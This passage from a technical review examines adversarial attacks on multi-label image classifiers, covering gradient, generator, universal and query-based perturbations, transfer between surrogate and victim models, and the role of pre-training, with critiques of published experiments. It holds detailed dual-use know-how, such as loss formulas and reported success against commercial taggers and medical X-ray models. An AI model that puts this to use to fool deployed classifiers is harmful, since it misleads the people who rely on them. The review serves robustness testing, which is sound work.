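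The gradient conflict barely lowered the success rate on ML-GCN, where the attack with the added second term still flipped the target on 99.9% of images. On ML-Decoder the conflict lowered the rate by about 25 percentage points, and GMLA recovered most of that loss with hardly any more side effects. Some of the recovery may come from GMLA's larger target set and not from the projection, because GMLA could flip related labels that the attack with the added term had to leave unchanged. The gain in consistency is weak evidence for the projection, since the larger target set is meant to produce that gain. The simple attacks also look far more consistent here than in the knowledge-graph paper, where they scored 28.1% and 5.1% on ML-GCN with the same 35 labels, so these rates must depend heavily on the set-up.

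Linear programming, by contrast, leaves the other labels almost untouched, but often no perturbation satisfies all its constraints at once. GMLA has only one constraint, on the summed loss, so one label that should stay unchanged can lose confidence while another gains it. This may be why a few unrelated labels still flip.

The conflict gets worse as the label list grows. On OpenImages, with 9,600 labels, the attack with the added term failed more often as Mahmood and Elhamifar raised the number of targets from one to five. With five targets, the attack that ignores other labels flipped 0.87% of the unrelated ones, or about 84 labels per image. GMLA flipped 0.06%, or about six labels per image.

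Mahmood and Elhamifar also tested the perturbations on other models, and GMLA's transferred best. For this test they scaled the perturbations to 0.1, ten times the budget in the table, and used only images on which the attack had fooled the surrogate. The transfer rates would be lower over all images.

### What carries over from single-class attacks

An attack that takes many small steps can fit the surrogate too closely. Researchers have developed a large number of remedies for single-class models, and Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks under common settings. Momentum is one of the simplest. Instead of following the current gradient, the attack follows a running total,

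$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla L(x_t)}{\|\nabla L(x_t)\|_1},$$

which keeps its direction steadier from step to step. Input variation computes the gradient on a randomly altered copy of the image, for example one resized and padded. An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once and averages their probabilities, their scores or their losses.

The table gives error rates on ImageNet, a single-class data set, for perturbations with a budget of 16/255. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the other models are convolutional networks.

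| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one step on ResNet-50 | surrogate, 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| ten steps on ResNet-50 | surrogate, 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| ten steps with momentum | surrogate, 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| momentum and random resizing | surrogate, 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
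| momentum on four convolutional surrogates | surrogate, 99.4% | surrogate, 100% | surrogate, 99.5% | 32.2% | 65.3% |

A plain ten-step attack fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers worse than a single-step attack that fools it only half the time. White-box success is therefore a poor guide for choosing a transfer attack. Adding momentum roughly doubles the transfer rate on the transformers, and combining momentum with either of the other two aids brings another large gain. OPS, the strongest input-variation method in the benchmark, combines many transformations with random noise and reached a 90.6% success rate on ViT with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

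All three aids change how the attack computes or combines gradients, not what the loss measures, so an evaluator can use them with either of the multi-label losses above. But some input variations make less sense when an image has several labels. Resizing and padding keep all the objects in view, but a crop may cut one out. Admix, which blends in part of an image from another category, could make an additional label partly true. The surrogates in an ensemble must share a label list, or at least the target labels. The table covers only models that pick one class, so the gains may not be as large on multi-label models.

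Wang and colleagues also warn about weak baselines. Several newer gradient methods did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older method that was already available for comparison. Papers on input variation have often compared their methods with plain gradient attacks rather than with other forms of input variation. The benchmark's own averages also need careful reading because they include results on the surrogates. For example, the basic ensemble's average of 66.8% includes four results near 100% on models whose gradients the attack used.

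### Generators trained on a surrogate

A perturbation generator is a neural network trained on many images to fool a surrogate. It can then perturb any new image in a single pass, whereas step-by-step attacks start afresh on each one. Aich and colleagues trained theirs in one hour on Pascal VOC and ten on MS-COCO, using two consumer graphics cards. Their generators, GAMA and LPD-Attack, target the surrogate's intermediate features instead of its label scores.

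GAMA uses a second model besides the surrogate. CLIP, which learned from about 400 million pairs of images and texts, turns pictures and sentences into comparable lists of numbers. Let $z$ be the surrogate's features for the clean image and $\hat z$ its features for the perturbed one. Let $\rho_{\text{img}}$ be CLIP's numbers for the clean image and $\rho_{\text{txt}}$ its numbers for a sentence that fits the image badly. Aich and colleagues train the generator to minimise the sum of three terms:

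$$L_{\text{surr}} = \cos(z, \hat z), \qquad L_{\text{img}} = -\tfrac{1}{n}\|\rho_{\text{img}} - \hat z\|_2^2,$$

$$L_{\text{txt}} = \tfrac{1}{n}\Big(\|\hat z - \rho_{\text{txt}}\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\ a - \|\hat z - z\|_2\big)\Big),$$

where $n$ is the length of the lists, 512, and $a$ is a margin. The first term drives the perturbed features away from the clean ones. The second drives them away from CLIP's description of the clean image. The third draws them toward the ill-fitting sentence and also penalises them for staying within $a$ of the clean features.

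Before training, GAMA generates a sentence of the form "a photo depicts cat and dog" for each pair of labels that occur together in at least one training image. During training, it draws a random batch of these sentences and selects the one least similar to the image. For a photograph of a sofa and a bottle, that might be the sentence for "car and bicycle". Using pairs treats every image as if it had two labels. Triples would fit crowded scenes better, but collecting the co-occurrence data for them would be tedious.

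In an ablation with a ResNet-152 surrogate, each added term made the attack stronger on both Pascal VOC and ImageNet, but it is less clear why. The surrogate and CLIP were trained separately, so matching coordinates in their feature vectors have no particular relation, and the distance between the vectors may mean very little. A sentence's vector might help only by giving the generator a fixed direction to push in. Replacing it with a random vector would test that. The formulas also give CLIP surprisingly little influence. If all the vectors have length 1 after normalisation, $L_{\text{img}}$ can vary by less than 0.008, while $L_{\text{surr}}$ can vary by 2.

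LPD-Attack needs no second model. It exploits the fact that different parts of a crowded scene look different to the surrogate. Consider a photograph of a person on a motorbike. The attack takes the perturbed features at one location, say the person's head, and compares them with the clean features at the same location and at $R$ other locations, such as the tyre and the engine. Let $q$ be the perturbed features, $c_0$ the clean features at the same location and $c_1,\dots,c_R$ those elsewhere. The patch loss is

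$$L_{\text{patch}} = -\log \frac{\exp(q\cdot c_0/\tau)}{\exp(q \cdot c_0/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{R} \exp(q\cdot c_i/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.07.$$

The fraction is close to 1 when the perturbed head still resembles the clean head, and it shrinks as the perturbed head becomes more like other parts of the picture. The generator learns to increase both this loss and the overall squared difference between clean and perturbed features. Both terms are averaged over several layers of the surrogate. Aich and colleagues got the best results with four layers and 256 other locations, but they used 128 locations to save time.

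Neither generator runs into the gradient conflict when used this way, because neither loss specifies which labels to flip or keep. For the same reason, an evaluator can use these generators to test for general disruption, but not to target specific changes, such as turning "bicycle" off and "person" on.

The targeted version of LPD-Attack seems to reintroduce a conflict between its loss terms. It replaces the overall feature difference with binary cross-entropy toward the target label and minimises the total. As written, this also minimises the patch loss, which works against the attack by pulling each location toward its clean features. In a white-box test with "person" as the target for every image, LPD-Attack scored 35.0%, hardly better than two older generators at 34.6% and 34.9%.

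### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that an attacker adds to any image. For a multi-label model, the attacker would want a different pattern for each set of target labels, and there are far too many sets. With only 25 labels there are 53,130 ways to choose five. Mahmood and Elhamifar, in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, presented at CVPR 2025, learn one pattern $u_i$ per label and add them up:

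$$u_T = \sum_{i \in T} u_i.$$

They clip the sum to the budget, which is 0.05 per colour value in their experiments.

Adding separately trained patterns together doesn't work for attacking several labels at once. On OpenImages, this method flipped all the target labels on 97.6% of images with one target, 29.6% with two, 6.3% with three and none with ten. Mahmood and Elhamifar therefore train each label's pattern with random mixtures of the other patterns already added, so that it still works when combined with them. They also keep the patterns orthogonal. The better of their two versions flipped all the targets on 95.2% of images even with twenty labels, compared with 96.8% for patterns trained for each specific set of targets.

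Their loss protects the other labels more loosely than GMLA does. For each label $j$ outside the target set, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\, -\tanh(h_j(x)\,h_j(x+u_T))\big),$$

which is zero as long as the score keeps its sign. A kept label can lose nearly all its confidence without adding to the penalty. The conflict remains all the same. When Mahmood and Elhamifar doubled the weight of the penalty on NUS-WIDE, the share of other labels that flipped fell from 8.3% to 6.6%, but success fell from 98.5% to 85.5%.

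They tested transfer between ML-Decoder and ASL, a classifier trained with the asymmetric loss. The table shows the share of images for which every targeted label flipped on the victim model.

| Surrogate → victim | Data | 1 target | 3 targets | 5 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL → ML-Decoder | NUS-WIDE | 89.9% | 78.4% | 75.4% |
| ML-Decoder → ASL | NUS-WIDE | 33.5% | 0.16% | 0% |
| ASL → ML-Decoder | MS-COCO | 42.9% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
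| ML-Decoder → ASL | MS-COCO | 64.8% | 34.5% | 21.2% |

Mahmood and Elhamifar conclude that the vulnerable regions for different labels are often common to both models. The first row supports that, but in the second, where the models' roles are reversed on the same data, transfer fails almost completely. On MS-COCO, transfer is better in the opposite direction. Two models are too few to explain this asymmetry, and an evaluator who tested only one direction could conclude either that attacks transfer well or that they barely transfer. The patterns trained for each particular set transferred just as unevenly, so composition is probably not the cause.

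### Attacks that query the victim instead

Label-only query attacks need no surrogate classifier or gradients. MLA-CoE, by Chen and colleagues, starts from an image with an object blurred out. It finds that object with a detector, as does ML-LBA, an earlier method by Kong and colleagues. The detector's training data must have the same labels as the victim, so the attacker still needs a suitable data set. If the blur also hides labels that should stay, MLA-CoE restores the wrongly blurred regions. If that fails, it blurs the whole image and pastes in patches that bring back the labels to keep.

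MLA-CoE then shrinks the alteration in three stages:

- A binary search between the original and the blurred image finds a weaker blend that still works.
- The attack divides the altered colour values into 1,000 groups and tries to restore about three quarters of each group. It keeps a change only if the victim's output is still the wanted one.
- It divides the remaining values into 50 groups, and later more, and improves them one group at a time with an evolutionary search. Any candidate that gives a wrong output counts as infinitely bad, and among the others the smallest $L_2$ norm wins.

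Checking the victim's answers strictly enforces the rule that other labels must stay the same, so there are no opposing gradients to reconcile. Chen and colleagues gave MLA-CoE, ML-LBA and a simpler boundary attack the same starting procedure and 10,000 queries per image. They tested 100 images from each data set, all with at least two labels. On ML-GCN with VOC 2007, MLA-CoE succeeded on 81% of images, ML-LBA on 41% and the boundary attack on 22%. On ML-LIW with the same data, the rates were 66%, 33% and 14%.

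These rates aren't directly comparable with those of a transfer attack. The $L_2$ limit was 38.8, the length of a perturbation that changes all 602,112 colour values by 0.05, but a query attack can concentrate the change in a few places. In MLA-CoE's successes on ML-GCN with VOC 2007, the largest change to any one value averaged 0.52, about eight times what a per-value budget of 16/255 allows. The search also only trims and rescales its initial alteration. If that alteration blurs a bicycle, the model may sometimes drop the "bicycle" label because the blur has removed part of the bicycle.

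## Measured transfer between multi-label image classifiers

Unlike a query attack, an attack built only on a surrogate gets no feedback from the victim, so its success depends on how similarly the two models react to the same perturbation. This section covers only transfer between models. The largest set of measurements on multi-label classifiers comes from the GAMA experiments of 2022, in which Aich and colleagues trained generators against three surrogates and tested them on six victims, all convolutional networks. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 10 out of 255.

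### How to read a transfer matrix

The entries in this transfer matrix for Pascal VOC are "Hamming scores" in percent, most likely intersection over union, so a lower score means the attack did more damage.

| Surrogate | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet121 | DenseNet169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 82.51 | 83.18 | 80.52 | 83.12 | 83.07 | 83.74 |
| VGG19 | 6.11 | surrogate, 5.89 | 41.17 | 45.57 | 44.58 | 53.11 |
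| ResNet-152 | 33.42 | 39.42 | 32.39 | surrogate, 20.46 | 49.54 | 49.76 |
| DenseNet169 | 44.25 | 52.89 | 48.83 | 53.25 | 50.96 | surrogate, 45.00 |

Reading along a row compares victims, and reading down a column compares surrogates. The cells marked "surrogate" are white-box results. Aich and colleagues include them in their row averages, which makes transfer look better than it is.

The perturbations from VGG19 almost wipe out VGG16's correct labels but leave DenseNet169 with more than half its score. To put a number on this, divide the victim's loss by the surrogate's own loss:

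$$\text{carried-over share} = \frac{c_V - a_V}{c_S - a_S},$$

where $c$ is the clean score, $a$ the score under attack, $V$ the victim and $S$ the surrogate. VGG19 itself loses 83.18 − 5.89 = 77.29 points. VGG16 loses 76.40, so about 99% of the damage carries over. DenseNet169 loses 30.63, or about 40%.

A weak white-box attack inflates the share, so a high share can be misleading. With DenseNet169 as the surrogate, the share carried to VGG16 is again 99%, but VGG16 loses only 38.26 points, half as much as before, because the attack is weak on DenseNet169 itself, which loses 38.74 points. VGG16 ends with a lower score than DenseNet169 (44.25 against 45.00) only because it started lower.

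Much of the apparent asymmetry between surrogates has the same cause. The share is 40% from VGG19 to DenseNet169 and 78% in the other direction, yet the losses are almost identical at 30.6 and 30.3 points. The points lost are the relevant measure for a tester assessing the danger to a particular victim. The share indicates how far a white-box test on the surrogate would overstate that danger.

### Does a shared architecture help the attacker?

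Of the three families, VGG appears to give the strongest evidence that related architectures share weaknesses. VGG16 and VGG19 differ mainly in depth, and transfer between them is 99%. The ResNet and DenseNet results support the idea much less. On Pascal VOC, ResNet-152 perturbations lower ResNet-50's score by about 48 points and VGG16's by 49. DenseNet169 perturbations also hurt VGG16 more than they hurt the closely related DenseNet121.

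VGG16 seems easy to attack in general. With DenseNet169 as the surrogate, GAP, an older generator attack in the same experiments, took only 7.7 points off DenseNet169 itself but 20.4 off VGG16. That gives a carried-over share of 267%, which makes no sense as a measure of transfer. Perhaps VGG16 is just sensitive to noise. The tables have no row for random noise of the same size, a control that Szegedy and colleagues included in 2013, so we can't tell how much of VGG16's loss is specific to the attack. Similarity to the surrogate must still matter, since VGG19 perturbations took 27 more points off VGG16 than ResNet-152 perturbations did.

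Of the surrogates, VGG19 has the best average in the matrix, but its lead comes from its results on VGG16 and on itself (the white-box case). On victims outside the surrogate's family, ResNet-152 perturbations lowered scores by an average of 40 points, compared with 37 for VGG19 and 33 for DenseNet169.

### A different ranking on MS-COCO

DenseNet169 is the weakest surrogate on Pascal VOC but the strongest on MS-COCO. This table gives the carried-over shares for both data sets, along with each surrogate's own loss, which is needed to interpret the shares.

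| Data, surrogate | Surrogate's loss | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet121 | DenseNet169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG19 | 77.3 points | 99% | – | 51% | 49% | 50% | 40% |
| VOC, ResNet-152 | 62.7 points | 78% | 70% | 77% | – | 54% | 54% |
| VOC, DenseNet169 | 38.7 points | 99% | 78% | 82% | 77% | 83% | – |
| COCO, VGG19 | 62.7 points | 99% | – | 61% | 60% | 71% | 69% |
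| COCO, ResNet-152 | 44.9 points | 92% | 86% | 78% | – | 87% | 81% |
| COCO, DenseNet169 | 58.9 points | 94% | 90% | 79% | 75% | 95% | – |

The COCO models start lower than their VOC counterparts, at about 66%, but most of them still lose more points when DenseNet169 is the surrogate. The generator trained against DenseNet169 pushed all five black-box victims below 24%. DenseNet169 perturbations lowered VGG19's score by 53 points, compared with 43 points in the other direction.

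In the supplement to the GAMA paper, Aich and colleagues also tested the COCO-trained generators on the VOC victims, and the results suggest that the COCO victims aren't simply easier to fool. The COCO generator with the DenseNet169 surrogate reduced the VOC victims to an average of 23.25%, while the VOC generator with the same surrogate architecture reduced them only to 49.19%. The VOC victims were therefore vulnerable, and something about the VOC surrogate or the training of its generator made the attack weak. Longer training on COCO can't fully explain the difference, because the VGG19 and ResNet-152 generators did slightly worse on VOC victims when trained on COCO than when trained on VOC. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the first matrix that DenseNet169 is a poor surrogate.

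### How much depends on the attack

On Pascal VOC, with VGG19 as the surrogate, transfer to the same target model varies greatly with the attack. GAP and CDA train their generators on the surrogate's final outputs, while TAP and BIA use its intermediate features.

| Attack | Score of VGG19, the surrogate | Score of ResNet-152 | Share carried to ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 16.60 | 76.24 | 10% |
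| CDA | 20.52 | 65.67 | 28% |
| TAP | 19.26 | 66.95 | 25% |
| BIA | 14.00 | 69.07 | 20% |
| GAMA | 5.89 | 45.57 | 49% |

All five attacks badly damage the surrogate. A tester who had run only GAP would have reported that ResNet-152 was nearly immune to perturbations from VGG19. A low number in a transfer matrix may therefore be due to a poor attack rather than a robust target.

GAMA beat the four older attacks in all 18 cells of the VOC matrix. On COCO, TAP did better than GAMA on average with VGG19 as the surrogate (17.68 against 18.54), BIA tied with GAMA with ResNet-152, and GAMA won by a wide margin only with DenseNet169. Aich and colleagues report an average absolute difference of about 4.46 points between GAMA and its closest rival on COCO. If the VGG19 loss is counted as negative, GAMA's average lead is 3.9 points, nearly all of it from DenseNet169.

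Most scores in the matrix come from a single training run per generator, so a difference of one or two points between two attacks could easily be luck. When Aich and colleagues trained the VGG19 generator five more times on VOC, ResNet-152's score under attack ranged from 45.5 to 50.9, while the white-box score hardly changed. The published score for DenseNet169, 53.11, was higher than in any of the five repeats, which averaged 50.70. Using the averages would only raise the carried-over share from 40% to 42%.

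GAMA's results depended far more on the choice of CLIP model, which supplies part of its training signal, than on the random seed. The six VOC victims averaged 33% with ViT-B/16, the CLIP model used in the main experiments, but between 48% and 50% with four other CLIP models, about the same as under the older BIA attack. Aich and colleagues conclude that transformer-based CLIP models work better than convolutional ones, but the transformer ViT-B/32 did no better than the two convolutional versions. The supplement gives ResNet-152 as the surrogate for this comparison, yet the ViT-B/16 scores match the VGG19 row of the main matrix, so the comparison may mix surrogates. GAMA's advantage could depend on one favourable combination of models.

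Using all three surrogates together did not help either. The combined generator left VOC victims at 43.6% and COCO victims at 23.3%, worse than the best single surrogate on both data sets. On four of the six VOC victims, it did worse than every single-surrogate generator. This is surprising because ensembles gave large gains in Wang and colleagues' benchmark of single-class attacks. Aich and colleagues suspect that the surrogates' intermediate features add little to one another. One generator may also need longer training to fool three models.

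### From multi-label surrogates to other tasks

The same generators also work on models that do not share the surrogate's labels or task. Six ordinary single-label classifiers averaged 73.8% accuracy on ImageNet without an attack. Perturbations from the VOC generators reduced this to 20–26%, depending on the surrogate, and those from the COCO generator for DenseNet169 reduced it to 12%.

These victim models lost a larger fraction of their score than the VOC classifiers did, but the scores aren't directly comparable. A multi-label classifier gets partial credit for the labels it still predicts correctly, while an ImageNet classifier gets none for predicting the wrong breed of dog. Shared pre-training may also have made the transfer easier.

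Fine-grained classifiers were more resistant to the attack. With ResNet-152 as the VOC surrogate, accuracy on a bird species data set fell from 87% to 28% for a ResNet-50 victim, but only to 65% for SENet154 and SE-ResNet101, which add a mechanism for weighting channels. ResNet-50 was also the most affected of the three on cars and aircraft. These results are better evidence that architecture affects transfer than the ResNet results in the VOC matrix, although the three victims may differ in more than architecture.

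Object detectors, which must locate each object as well as name it, were also vulnerable. They are scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and here counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half. Four COCO detectors averaged 0.594 without an attack and 0.121 under attack by the generator trained on VOC against ResNet-152. Training on COCO against DenseNet169 lowered the average to 0.056. Two of the four, DETR and Deformable DETR, pass the image features through a transformer. DETR scored higher than the convolutional Faster R-CNN without an attack but lower under the VOC attack (0.080 compared with 0.172), so the transformer gave it no visible protection.

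Deployed image taggers are a closer match to multi-label classifiers, since they return a list of labels. *S⁴ST* (2024) attacked three commercial taggers, from Google, Microsoft and Baidu, in the other direction, using a single-label ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the surrogate. The attack, also called S⁴ST, rescales the image in various ways while computing the gradient. For each of five target labels, such as "parachute", it altered 100 images, and an attempt succeeded if the returned list included the target or a close equivalent. The average success rate was 69.6% with one surrogate and 91.7% with several. Baidu's service, the only one also tested on unaltered images, never returned a target label for them. These results show that an attacker can add a chosen label to the output of an unknown system, but the success rate doesn't measure how many of the original labels remain.

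### The one adversarially trained victim

Adversarial training fits a model to perturbed images as well as clean ones. Aich and colleagues tested one adversarially trained victim, a single-label ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Its accuracy stayed between about 44.8% and 45.6% under every attack. One of these attacks, a GAMA generator trained on COCO against DenseNet169, cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 74.6% to 11.0%.

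That is an impressive difference, but the hardened model was also about 29 points less accurate on clean images. The test used only perturbations from ordinary surrogates, and a comparison of targeted single-label attacks in *S⁴ST* suggests that a better surrogate can matter a great deal. On two adversarially trained ImageNet models, 12 of the 13 attacks succeeded less than 32% of the time. The exception, DRA, adapts the surrogate using 1.2 million images before attacking, and it reached 73% and 72%. This shows that a model whose results barely change under five ordinary attacks isn't necessarily safe, and that such a test is weak evidence of safety. It doesn't show that DRA would break the victim in the GAMA test, because the two ImageNet models had trained against much smaller perturbations.

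Cleaning up the image before classification gave mixed results. Aich and colleagues put a median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, in front of three ImageNet classifiers. Their average accuracy under GAMA was 36% with the blur, compared with about 14% undefended. With a neural network built to remove perturbations, it was 11%, so the network gave no protection from GAMA, and it also lowered accuracy on clean images by several points.

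### LPD-Attack and a suspiciously flat matrix

LPD-Attack, which makes each part of a scene resemble other parts in the surrogate's features, comes with a smaller matrix of three surrogates and three victims. Aich and colleagues used the same budget, architectures and data sets as in the GAMA experiments. These are the scores on Pascal VOC:

| Surrogate | VGG19 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet169 |
|---|---|---|---|
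| no attack | 83.18 | 83.12 | 83.73 |
| VGG19 | surrogate, 42.62 | 57.84 | 59.66 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.07 | surrogate, 57.22 | 59.63 |
| DenseNet169 | 45.82 | 57.21 | surrogate, 58.23 |

ResNet-152 loses about 26 points whether the perturbation comes from its own gradients or from another network. This looks like almost perfect transfer, but ResNet-152 ended between 57.2% and 58.9% across all four attacks and all three surrogates. GAP lowered ResNet-152's score by 24 points here, but by only 7 in the GAMA experiments with VGG19 as the surrogate. GAP's white-box score on VGG19 also differed, at 45.60 here and 16.60 there, so the two sets of results can't be pooled.

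As in the medical tests by Curl and colleagues, something other than the attack is probably causing much of the damage. One candidate is the image processing that Aich and colleagues describe in their supplement. They normalise images with a mean and standard deviation before feeding them to the generator, and they clamp every perturbed image to the range from 0 to 1, a "trick" that they say increased transferability. Normalised colour values are negative wherever the original is darker than average. If the clamping acts on those values, it flattens all these areas to one level, which would harm many images without any attack. Whether it does is unclear from the description, but running the clean images through the same processing would show it.

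The single-label tests don't have this pattern. With ResNet-152 as the VOC surrogate, GAP barely affected six ImageNet classifiers, which still averaged 73.1%, while LPD-Attack reduced them to 45.1%. With DenseNet169 as the COCO surrogate, LPD-Attack reached 27.5%, and its closest rival, which is TAP under another name, reached 42.4%. TAP reached 29.5% in the same setting in the GAMA experiments. LPD-Attack therefore seems to have an advantage on other tasks within its own experiment, but its multi-label matrix provides little evidence about transfer between multi-label classifiers.

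### Transformers and vision-language models

Almost everything above concerns convolutional networks from before 2022. *S⁴ST* reports the best measurement on multi-label transformer victims, a small test on chest X-rays. The attack used a DenseNet121 as the surrogate, and the victims were two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. Each victim classified 14 conditions, but the attack targeted only cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. It altered 467 images without the condition, with a budget of 8/255, to make them look positive. The score is the AUC, the probability that a victim ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

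| Victim | No attack | Plain iterative attack | S⁴ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, pre-trained on X-rays | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| ViT-S, pre-trained on X-rays | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B, pre-trained on X-rays | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Under the strong attack, both convolutional victims ranked altered healthy images above truly positive ones more often than not. The transformers lost about half as much AUC. Pre-training alone doesn't explain the difference, because the DenseNet121 victim was also pre-trained on X-rays and lost as much as the ResNet-50. Architecture probably matters, though the test has only 33 positive images, which makes each AUC uncertain by roughly 0.05. AUC also ignores the decision threshold, so the table doesn't show how many decisions flipped. Testing with only the plain attack would have shown almost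 no transfer to any victim.

All the perturbations in that test came from a convolutional surrogate. Attacks may transfer more easily from a transformer to a convolutional network. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which covers single-label image classifiers, every attack succeeded far more often from the transformer ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3 than in the reverse direction. But transformers aren't always harder to attack. The S⁴ST experiments used a single-label ResNet-50 to make COCO detectors report a car. The share of images with a detected car rose from 9% to 65% on a detector built on the transformer Swin, and from 10% to 38% on one built on ResNet-101.

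As of December 2026, there appears to be no published transfer matrix for transformer or vision-language models trained as multi-label classifiers. Curl and colleagues never trained their transformers on the medical labels, and Mahmood and Elhamifar tested transfer only between ASL and ML-Decoder. Recent work on vision-language systems measures transfer on other tasks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) has a surrogate-by-victim table for COCO images and visual question answering, and *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) studies transfer from CLIP to models derived from it, on tasks such as image retrieval and object detection. A November 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues still tests its multi-label attack on ML-GCN and ML-LIW. Someone assessing a transformer-based tagger therefore has to measure its transfer matrix from scratch, preferably with surrogates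 of both kinds and more than one attack.

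## How training data, pre-training and label sets affect transfer between models

A transfer matrix shows which surrogates produce attacks that work against which victims, but not why. Two models can differ in their training images, starting weights, label lists and input format, and any of these differences can stop a perturbation made on one model from working on the other. Most of the controlled evidence comes from single-label classifiers, so anyone testing a multi-label system has to rely largely on single-label results.

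### When a label flips on the victim

Let $h_j^S$ and $h_j^V$ be the surrogate's and the victim's scores for label $j$, and let $m_j$ be the victim's margin, the distance between its score and the threshold. Suppose the label is on, and the attacker takes a single step of $L_2$ length ε directly against the surrogate's gradient. To a first approximation, the label flips on the victim when

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla h_j^V(x)\|_2\,\cos\theta_j > m_j,$$

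where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the two models' gradients for that label. If the label is off, the attacker steps along the gradient instead, and the condition is the same.

Suppose an attack takes a step of length 0.5, the victim's gradient has length 4, and the label's margin is 1.5. If the cosine between the step and the gradient is 0.9, the victim's score falls by 0.5 × 4 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the label flips, but at a cosine of 0.3 the score falls by only 0.6 and the label stays on. The break-even cosine is 0.75, an angle of about 41°.

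Each label has its own margin, gradient and angle, so an attack can succeed on one label and fail on another in the same image. Suppose the cosine is 0.9 for "person" and 0.3 for "bicycle", and the attack removes "person" but not "bicycle". A third label, "bottle", could also have a cosine of 0.3 and still flip if its margin were only 0.5. When one perturbation targets several labels, the relevant cosine for each label is between the shared step and the direction that would flip that label fastest on the victim model.

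Demontis and colleagues derive how gradient size and alignment affect transfer between binary classifiers, and add a third factor, the variance of the surrogate's loss landscape. When this variance is high, the attack can get stuck in a local optimum that does not exist on the victim.

The condition is only reliable for small steps, because gradients change as the input moves. If the victim's score curves upward along the step with a second derivative of 3, the curvature reduces the fall in the score by ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 0.375. The score in the successful example then falls by 1.425 instead of 1.8, and the label doesn't flip. This correction grows with the square of the budget. An attack with many steps also follows many different gradients, so the starting angle may not predict the final result well. The condition is more useful for explaining a transfer result than for planning a black-box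 attack, because it depends on the victim's gradients.

### Pre-training

Developers often start from a network already trained on a large general data set. Two models with the same pre-training might keep similar features, which would align their gradients. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested this on one multi-label task and two binary ones. The multi-label models detected 14 conditions in chest X-rays, with an additional output for "no finding". The binary models detected either diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs or cancer in lymph-node tissue.

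They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 on the same images, starting from either ImageNet weights or random weights. The attacks could change each colour value by up to about 2.5 steps out of 255. The table shows the victim's AUC, averaged over a one-step and a 20-step attack and, for the X-rays, also over labels.

| Surrogate and victim | Retinal photographs (binary) | Chest X-rays (multi-label) | Lymph-node tissue (binary) |
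|---|---|---|---|
| no attack, pre-trained victim | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| no attack, victim trained from scratch | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| same architecture, both pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| same architecture, both from scratch | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| different architectures, both pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| different architectures, both from scratch | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

When attacks were transferred between different architectures, the X-ray victim models lost 0.28 of their AUC if both models were pre-trained and 0.11 if neither was. Pre-training strengthened transfer even more on the retinal photographs but weakened it on the tissue images. Bortsova and colleagues point out that transfer increased most where pre-training had most improved clean performance. They suggest that networks keep more of their ImageNet features when those features are useful. That is plausible,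 but three tasks are limited evidence for a pattern.

Better alignment may only partly explain the X-ray results, because the pre-trained X-ray models may also have been easier to attack, with larger gradients or smaller margins. When the architectures differed, a pre-trained victim lost 0.19 to attacks from a surrogate trained from scratch, while a victim trained from scratch lost only 0.10 to attacks from a pre-trained surrogate. On the retinal photographs, however, the pre-trained victim lost only 0.08 to attacks from a surrogate trained from scratch, so the match between the models clearly mattered there.

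Bortsova and colleagues also ran a noise control, which the GAMA experiments lack. When they shuffled each perturbation's values across the pixels, the AUC of X-ray models trained from scratch stayed at 0.75. The damage from the unshuffled perturbations therefore came from their pattern and not just their size.

Two later single-label studies support the idea that pre-training matters. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) built 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones, the pre-trained networks to which developers add their own final layers. They made about 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and victims with the same backbone. Transfer attacks were nearly as successful as white-box attacks when the victim's developers had trained only the added layers, but much less effective when they had trained all the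 weights. Attacks weakened most when the attackers didn't know which of these methods the developers had used, and second most when they didn't know the tuning data set. Not knowing the number of added layers made little difference.

Arakelyan and colleagues also attacked the backbone alone, changing the image until its features pointed away from the original ones. This attack worked better than almost all the surrogates. The result should concern anyone who builds a multi-label model on a public backbone, because every label's score depends on the same representation and the attacker doesn't need the label list. However, the attacker can't choose which labels to flip, and the experiments didn't include a multi-label victim.

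Two of Arakelyan and colleagues' comparisons are weaker than they look. The backbone attack beat a query-based attack that was limited to ten queries per image, though they put the usual budget at 1,000 to 100,000. They also conclude that having the backbone's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything else about the victim's training. But the surrogates that represented "everything else" came from the same backbone, so the test doesn't separate the two kinds of knowledge.

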